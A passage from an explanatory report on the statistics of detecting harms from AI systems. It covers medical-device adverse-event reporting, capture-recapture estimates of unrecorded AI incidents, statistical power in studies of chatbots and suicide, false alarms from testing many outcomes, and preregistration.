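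Either OpenAI or an outside organisation could run a formal system. OpenAI would know when it had changed ChatGPT and could correct a fault itself, but it could also ignore the results or keep them secret. An outside organisation could publish the results, but it would depend on unreliable funding and would lack OpenAI's data. The missing data would seriously hinder the test for groups, which requires each group's share of users.

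Someone also has to analyse the collected complaints together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no case in which the collection as a whole led to enforcement or legislation, although academics have found worrying patterns in it.

### Adverse-event reports on AI medical devices

The closest working example for AI is the United States' system for reporting harm from medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains that manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report suspected harm from a device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while doctors and patients may report it voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE and include the device's name, the type of event and a written description.

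Few reports concern AI. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in health care, cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care and 4% near misses. That makes about 43 reports of harm, far too few to calculate useful reporting ratios for individual devices. The review also cites a study in which 43 of 903 authorised AI devices were recalled.

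Many failures would never lead to a report. If a program overlooks a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, neither the radiologist nor the patient knows anything has gone wrong. When the cancer appears a year later, the doctor who finds it may not know that a program read the earlier scan.

The reports that do exist leave out a lot. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found some columns completely empty. Other entries were often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports also contained nothing about the data that developers had used to train and test the programs, which, according to the paper, is the source of some of the most significant risks. For example, a report of a missed tumour in a Black patient would not show whether the program had been trained mostly on scans of white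 patients.

Unless a report identifies the software version, an analyst may also combine failures of an old program with those of its replacement. *From model failure to system harm* reports that 44.9% of a sample of authorised radiology AI devices had received new software versions. AI medical devices are also difficult to compare with one another because, as *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes, they range from implants to software that runs on an ordinary computer.

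*Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* concludes that underreporting prevents MAUDE from showing how common any type of event is, though it can indicate what kinds of risk exist. Databases in other countries may be no better. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a review of three jurisdictions, notes concerns that many events remain hidden and that the details of reported events are often not public.

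*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* proposes ways to adapt MAUDE to AI and ways to monitor devices without relying on reports of individual events. The second approach is more promising for diffuse harm. A hospital that routinely compared a program's readings with patients' later diagnoses would find missed tumours even if nobody had reported one.

VAERS had important advantages in the case of myocarditis. Each vaccination had a date, official figures showed roughly how many people of each age and sex had received one, and a young man with sudden chest pain usually sees a doctor. An AI program that reads scans in the background has none of these advantages.

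### Estimating what every list has missed

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If 15% of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about 15% of all the fish. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, on lists of cases. If one list has n₁ incidents, another has n₂, and m incidents appear on both, then:

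estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one list of AI incidents has 400 entries, another has 300, and 60 appear on both. The estimated total is 400 × 300 ÷ 60 = 2,000. Together the lists contain 640 different incidents, so about 1,360 are missing from both.

This works only if an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Suppose there really were 2,000 incidents, but newspapers covered only 500 and both lists rely on newspapers. The first list includes 80% of the covered incidents, or 400, and the second includes 60%, or 300. If they choose independently, they will have 240 in common, and the estimate will be:

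400 × 300 ÷ 240 = 500

The method has correctly estimated the number of incidents in the news, but it has missed the other 1,500.

The main public databases of AI incidents are likely to miss many of the same incidents. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, and believe that the two databases' sources overlap substantially. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, and most of them submit incidents they happen to read about. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

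The estimate also depends heavily on the overlap between the two databases. If the OECD's monitor contained all 1,460 incidents from the other database, the estimated total would be 9,218. If it contained half of them, the total would be about 18,400, and if it contained a tenth, about 92,000.

Matching the entries is also difficult, because the OECD's software may split one long-running story into several events. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database and another public collection, AIAAIC, record different information about each incident. An analyst who misses half of the shared incidents will double the estimate. Shared news sources make the estimate too low, but there is no reason to expect this to cancel out the increase from missed matches.

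Cases can also be copied from one list to another. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) compares this to setting aside some fish from the first catch and counting them again in the second. If a contributor finds an incident in the OECD's monitor and submits it to the AI Incident Database, the match doesn't help estimate how many incidents both have missed.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, because analysts can't assess whether two lists are independent without a further source. But even three lists may not show how the lists are related. Jones and colleagues used records of drug treatment, arrests and probation to estimate how many people in England used heroin or crack cocaine. The lists contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models with different assumptions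 about how the lists were related all fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000.

Lists from institutions that work separately are a better basis for estimating how many cases went unreported. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* compared official and church records of deaths. It first merged two official sources that depended on each other, because treating them as separate would have made the records look more complete than they were. For harms from AI, an insurer's complaint files and a patients' organisation's helpline records might be reasonably independent, although a patient who complains to one may be more likely to contact the other.

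A count of unrecorded incidents also doesn't show how many people they harmed. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) therefore estimates the number of both unrecorded incidents and deaths in them.

Capture-recapture can be more useful when the lists record an illness, whatever its cause. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied it to ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rate was 0.57 per 100,000 people a year among those who had served in the war zone and 0.38 among the others, a relative risk of 1.5. The lists had missed a larger share of cases among those who served there. Correcting for the missed cases in both groups raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, and the relative risk to about 1.7.

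A similar study of chatbots could combine hospitals' and family doctors' lists of patients who had harmed themselves, then compare the corrected rates of self-harm among chatbot users and non-users. It would need records of who used a chatbot, but it could include patients whose doctors had never asked about chatbot use.

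## How small a harm each method could detect

If a study finds no significant difference in self-harm between chatbot users and non-users, it might be because chatbots don't increase self-harm or because the study was too small to detect the increase. Statistical power is the chance that a study would detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect of that size.

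In the invented hospitals, the program raised deaths from 200 to 220. Even an analyst who knew exactly how many deaths to expect without the program would need to count at least 228 to call the increase significant. With a true average of 220, the count would fall short of that about 70% of the time, and she would report no significant effect even though the program causes 20 extra deaths a year.

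A useful approximation for 80% power is:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

To be detected reliably, a harm has to be at least about 2.8 standard errors in size. An estimate has to be about two standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the other 0.8 allows for the chance that the estimate falls below the true effect. For a count of deaths, the standard error is roughly the square root of the expected number. With 200 expected deaths, the standard error is about 14, so an AI system would have to cause about 40 additional deaths, a 20% increase. With 2,000 expected deaths, the standard error is about 45, and a 6% increase would be enough. Halving the smallest detectable percentage increase takes about four times as much data.

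### Deaths during the WannaCry attack

The National Audit Office found no reports of harm to patients from WannaCry. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) looked for harm in hospital records instead, comparing the week of the attack with other weeks between April and June 2017.

That week, 310 people died in England's emergency departments, about 11 fewer than the 320.6 predicted by the researchers' model, with a 95% confidence interval from 48 fewer to 27 more. The researchers reported finding no difference in mortality.

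But WannaCry infected only 34 trusts. The published totals imply that about 28 of these had emergency departments, and those 28 would normally account for about 57 of the 310 deaths. If deaths there had risen by a third, roughly the increase Neprash and colleagues estimated for American hospitals, there would have been 19 extra deaths. That is well within the interval for the whole country.

The direct comparison of infected and uninfected trusts is not much more informative. It found a difference of 0 deaths per trust per day, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.1. The average trust had only 0.3 deaths a day, so the upper limit is a rise of about a third. That figure is uncertain because the published limit of 0.1 is rounded and could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15. With about 57 expected deaths, the study had at best a two-in-three chance of detecting a rise of a third, and about a one-in-three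 chance of detecting a rise of a fifth.

The study also counted only deaths in emergency departments, so the English figures would not include a patient who died on a ward two days after a delayed scan. The American estimate concerns patients who had already been admitted. Infected trusts also had 6% fewer emergency attendances, so some patients who died may have gone to the comparison trusts instead, which would hide harm.

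The effect in England could have been smaller because a researcher stopped WannaCry from spreading on the evening of the first day, and hospitals may have moved senior staff to urgent care. Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm and mention that a study of a doctors' strike, which used the same method, may have had too little statistical power. Their result is good evidence against a large national rise in emergency department deaths, but weak evidence about whether the attack killed anyone.

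### What a clean record can rule out

Sometimes a study finds no cases of harm at all. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a company tests a chatbot in 1,000 conversations with simulated suicidal users and finds no dangerous reply, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by what statisticians call the rule of three. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 12 million conversations with signs of suicidal planning in 2025. At that rate, 36,000 of them would have included a dangerous reply. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need three million test conversations without a dangerous reply.

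Even that calculation overstates how sensitive the tests are. A thousand slight variations on ten prompts are closer to ten independent trials than to a thousand. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real conversations and that the people grading the replies recognise dangerous ones.

### How many suicides national statistics could miss

The United States recorded 48,824 suicides in 2024. Chance alone would typically move that count by about its square root, 221, so if analysts knew exactly how many suicides to expect, they could reliably detect a change of about 620, or 1.3%.

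Nobody knows precisely how many suicides to expect in the United States in a given year. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) lists the total for each year since 2003. With the 2024 figure added, yearly changes range from a 3.2% fall in 2020 to a 4.9% rise in 2017. The average is a 2.1% rise, and a typical year differs from that average by 2.2 percentage points, more than three times as much as chance alone would produce. Given these swings, a one-year change would have to be about 6%, or 3,000 deaths, before analysts could expect to notice it.

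According to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), 49% of American adults use chatbots. If they had all started in the same year and were otherwise at average risk of suicide, chatbots would have had to raise or lower their risk by about 12% to change the national number of suicides by 6%.

The share of people using chatbots grew from 33% to 49% over two years, or about eight percentage points a year. With growth from 41% to 49% in a year, chatbots would have to more than double users' risk to raise the national total by 6%, or cut users' risk by nearly 60% to lower it by the same amount.

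Comparing recent totals with an older forecast would capture the accumulated effect, but forecasts are unreliable. Suicides rose by an average of 2.9% a year between 2003 and 2018. An analyst who extended that trend would have expected about 54,200 suicides in 2022, but there were 49,476, nearly 5,000 fewer. ChatGPT can explain little of that gap because it opened to the public only a month before the year ended. An error that large could hide a one-fifth change in suicide risk among all current chatbot users.

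The latest figures do not show whether US suicides rose or fell in 2025. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, counted 48,789 suicides in 2025 from records received by May 2026, 35 fewer than in 2024. By September, KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) put the total nearly 250 above 2024. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

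Reports of individual cases can miss an effect that is too small to show in national totals. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) counts 11 suicides that people have linked to chatbots since March 2023, and cautions that a link does not establish a cause. Chatbots could be causing or preventing several hundred American suicides a year without producing many more reported cases or a visible change in the national total.

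Parikh and colleagues cite a survey in which two-thirds of teenagers had used a chatbot, and such wide use makes an effect easier to detect. But chance variation is proportionally larger in a smaller group. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) gives 2,106 suicides among 15- to 19-year-olds in 2024. That number commonly varies by about 4% by chance, compared with 0.9% for the national total. Even if the forecast were perfect, chatbots would have to change teenage users' risk by about 9% for the figures to show it reliably. For adults and teenagers combined, the equivalent is under 3%. Looking only at teenagers therefore helps only if chatbots affect them much more strongly than users overall.

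### Comparing users with non-users

Linking individual chatbot use to death records would make small harms much easier to detect. If analysts knew which of the roughly 48,000 people who die by suicide each year had used a chatbot, they could detect a difference in risk as small as about 2.6% between users and non-users. A recession or a harsh winter would affect both groups, so most of the yearly variation in suicides would cancel out.

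Nobody has such a register, but a large sample could still detect a moderate effect on common outcomes. Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts* reports that 2.2 million people said they had attempted suicide in 2024 and 14.3 million had seriously considered it. At those rates, a study that followed a million adults for a year, half of them chatbot users, would have roughly this power:

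| Outcome | Expected cases | Smallest rise in users' risk it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 180 | 50% |
| Suicide attempt | 8,300 | 6% |
| Serious thoughts of suicide | 54,000 | 2.4% |

Counting suicidal thoughts and attempts is an imperfect substitute for counting deaths. A chatbot that persuaded people to hand over their guns might prevent deaths without changing the number of people who think about suicide.

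Selection is a larger problem. A study that can detect a difference of 2.4% will easily detect a false difference of 80% caused by selection, as in the earlier example of teenagers prone to depression, and its narrow interval will make the error look convincing.

Random assignment removes that bias, but randomized studies are usually much smaller. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) randomly gave some patients of 117 doctors access to a medical chatbot. Patients with access made 5,838 visits and those without made 5,828. If the visits were independent, a trial of that size could detect a rise from 10% to about 11.6% in a common outcome, such as a return visit, but an outcome that follows one visit in a thousand would have to more than triple to be detected.

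The trial also included 62 doctors whose patients did not receive the chatbot. This lets the researchers check whether doctors who see chatbot users begin to treat their other patients differently, which a simple comparison of users and non-users would miss.

### Limits that more data does not remove

As AI spreads, researchers have fewer unexposed people to compare with users. If 95% of adults used chatbots, a study would need about five times as many participants to detect the same harm as it would if half did, and the remaining 5% would probably be unusual in other ways. Exposure to AI search summaries is already close to that level. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults see them at least sometimes, and the other 23% may include people who see them without noticing.

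People in a comparison group can also start using AI during a study. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share in 2024. About one in five people who had not done so in 2024 would therefore have started within a year. Unless researchers keep measuring use, they will still count these people as unexposed, and the two groups will look more alike than they should.

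AI products can also change during a study. If one version of a chatbot raises users' risk by 20% for six months and its replacement lowers it by 10% for six months, a year-long study will find an average rise of about 5%. More participants would narrow the confidence interval around 5%, but neither version had that effect. Parikh and colleagues point out that the most rigorous research on AI's effects used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

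Harms that take years to appear are even harder to detect. Two years of data on a million new smokers would reveal hardly any of the lung cancer that smoking causes. If heavy chatbot use in childhood affects health at 30, even a very large study can't detect the effect until its participants reach that age. The chatbot will be long gone by then, though the result could still help the people who used it.

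Finally, outcomes may go unrecorded or be recorded wrongly. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* (2026) notes that officials may record some suicides as accidental overdoses. The relative risk will still be right if this happens equally often among chatbot users and non-users, but it will be too low if overdoses make up more of the users' suicides, because a larger share of those suicides will be missed.

### False alarms from testing many outcomes

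Small studies miss real harm, but studies that test many outcomes often find harm that does not exist. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm among 20 unrelated outcomes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Comparing many groups can produce significant differences by chance, as the state figures in Garnett and Zehner illustrate. They compared suicide rates in 2022 and 2023 for the 50 states and the District of Columbia. If no underlying rate had changed, about 2.6 of the 51 comparisons would have been significant on average. Five were significant, and chance alone would produce five or more about one time in nine. None of the five would pass the Bonferroni correction, which here requires a P value below 0.001.

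Arkansas was the only state with a significant rise in suicides, 12.2%. If its hospitals had started using an AI program that year, the rise could have looked like strong evidence against the program. But suicides there fell from 626 to 592 the next year, while Iowa and Connecticut, two of the states with significant falls, saw much of their decline reversed. The American Association of Suicidology advises readers to use several years of state data for this reason.

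Choosing an outcome after seeing the data can amount to running many tests without reporting them. Gotkine (2026), in *Proportion of ED Visits for Suspected Suicide Down From 2021 to 2025*, reports that suspected suicide attempts made up a falling share of emergency visits, with some of the largest declines among adolescents. Yet the number of people who reported in surveys that they had attempted suicide rose by 454,000 between 2021 and 2024, according to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center. Neither trend is good evidence about chatbots, but because chatbots spread during the same years, their defenders and critics could each cite the trend that suits them.

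A dispute over the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, in which a teenage girl kills herself, shows how much statistical adjustments can affect whether a study finds harm. Bridge and colleagues found that suicides among boys aged 10 to 17 rose after the series was released in 2017. *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (Romer, 2020) used the same data but adjusted for national trends and for the tendency of each month to resemble the last. After these adjustments, suicides among boys rose no more in April, when the series came out, than in March, before anyone could watch it. The April increase among girls was small and not statistically significant.

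Romer had also argued that the story should affect girls more than boys. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that boys might identify with the main character too, and that boys account for most suicides at that age because they tend to choose more lethal methods. Because both arguments are plausible and were made after the results were known, a rise in either sex could have counted as confirmation.

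Studies elsewhere have not resolved the question. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of research on the series, includes a Canadian study that found 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30 in Ontario, an increase of 18%. The series had an exact release date and the deaths were well recorded. Chatbots spread gradually, so any effect they have on suicides would probably be harder to establish.

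Low power raises the share of findings that are false alarms. If researchers tested 100 possible harms from AI, of which 10 were real, then with 80% power they would find 8 real harms and about 4 or 5 false ones. With 30% power they would find only 3 real harms and just as many false ones as before, so most of their findings would be wrong.

Even when the analyst at the invented hospitals correctly detects the harm, she overstates it by at least 40%. The program causes 20 extra deaths, but her result is significant only if she estimates at least 28.

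Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but make real harm harder to detect. If researchers test 50 outcomes and apply the Bonferroni correction, the smallest effect they can reliably detect grows by almost half. They would need more than twice as much data to detect effects as small as before.

### Registering the test in advance

A better remedy is for researchers to choose the main test before they see the results. In preregistration, they publish a dated plan that names the outcome, group, period, comparison and statistical method. They can still examine other outcomes, but readers will know which result came from the planned test.

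Researchers studying the Netflix series could have specified in a plan whether to examine boys or girls, how many months to cover and how to handle trends. Ghafur and colleagues faced a similar choice in the WannaCry study, which examined ten measures of hospital activity. Emergency admissions rose by a statistically significant 1%, but the researchers dismissed this because admissions had also been higher in the weeks before and after the attack. That was sensible, and it would have been even more convincing if they had written down the rule beforehand.

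Registering an analysis plan is less useful when the data are already public, because researchers may have looked at them before writing the plan. They can avoid this problem by planning a test on deaths that have not yet happened. National death figures become final about 11 months after the end of the year, so researchers who published a plan in December 2026 to test deaths in 2027 could have the result in late 2028.

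Nobody can register a test for a harm they have not thought of. Doctors noticed the malformations from thalidomide without having planned to look for them, and ignoring them for that reason would have been absurd. A surprising pattern should lead to a registered test on new data. If the possible harm is severe and the precaution imposes little burden, a regulator can act before the result of that test arrives.

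Registering a study's plan does not correct for confounding. A company could also register a study too small to find anything, then advertise the lack of a significant effect. Plans should therefore state the smallest harm that would matter and the study's chance of detecting it. Readers could then tell before a trial began that it would be uninformative if, for example, it had only a 30% chance of detecting a 10% rise in deaths.

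The sizes in this table come from the worked examples and would change with the amount of data:

| Method | Size of harm it could find | Speed | Kind of harm it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of individual cases | A single distinctive case; among cases that look alike, only a risk that at least doubles | Weeks to years | Harm that leaves specific evidence, such as a transcript |
| Incident reports | A single event, but not a rate | Days to months | Sudden, visible failures |
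| Patterns in complaints | A group with about 1.2 times its expected share of complaints, given several hundred complaints | Weeks to years | Bad outcomes that people notice, even if they don't know the cause |
| Usage logs | Small changes in how often a system gives bad replies | Hours to weeks | Faults in the system's behaviour, but not their effects on users |
| National totals compared with expectation | About 3,000 suicides in one year, or 6% | One to two years | Large, sudden changes in outcomes that officials record |
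| Sudden changes in access | About 1.2 percentage points in hospital deaths, from 74 ransomware attacks | Months to years after the change | Harm that starts or stops soon after access does |
| Comparison of users and non-users | A 50% rise in suicides or a 6% rise in attempts, among a million adults | One year to decades | Gradual harm, if researchers can account for who chooses to use AI |
| Randomised trial | A rise from 10% to 11.6%, with about 5,800 visits in each group | Months to a few years | Common outcomes that appear quickly |
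| Calculation from a known dose-response curve | Any size, but without observing the harm | As soon as exposure is known | Familiar hazards, such as air pollution |
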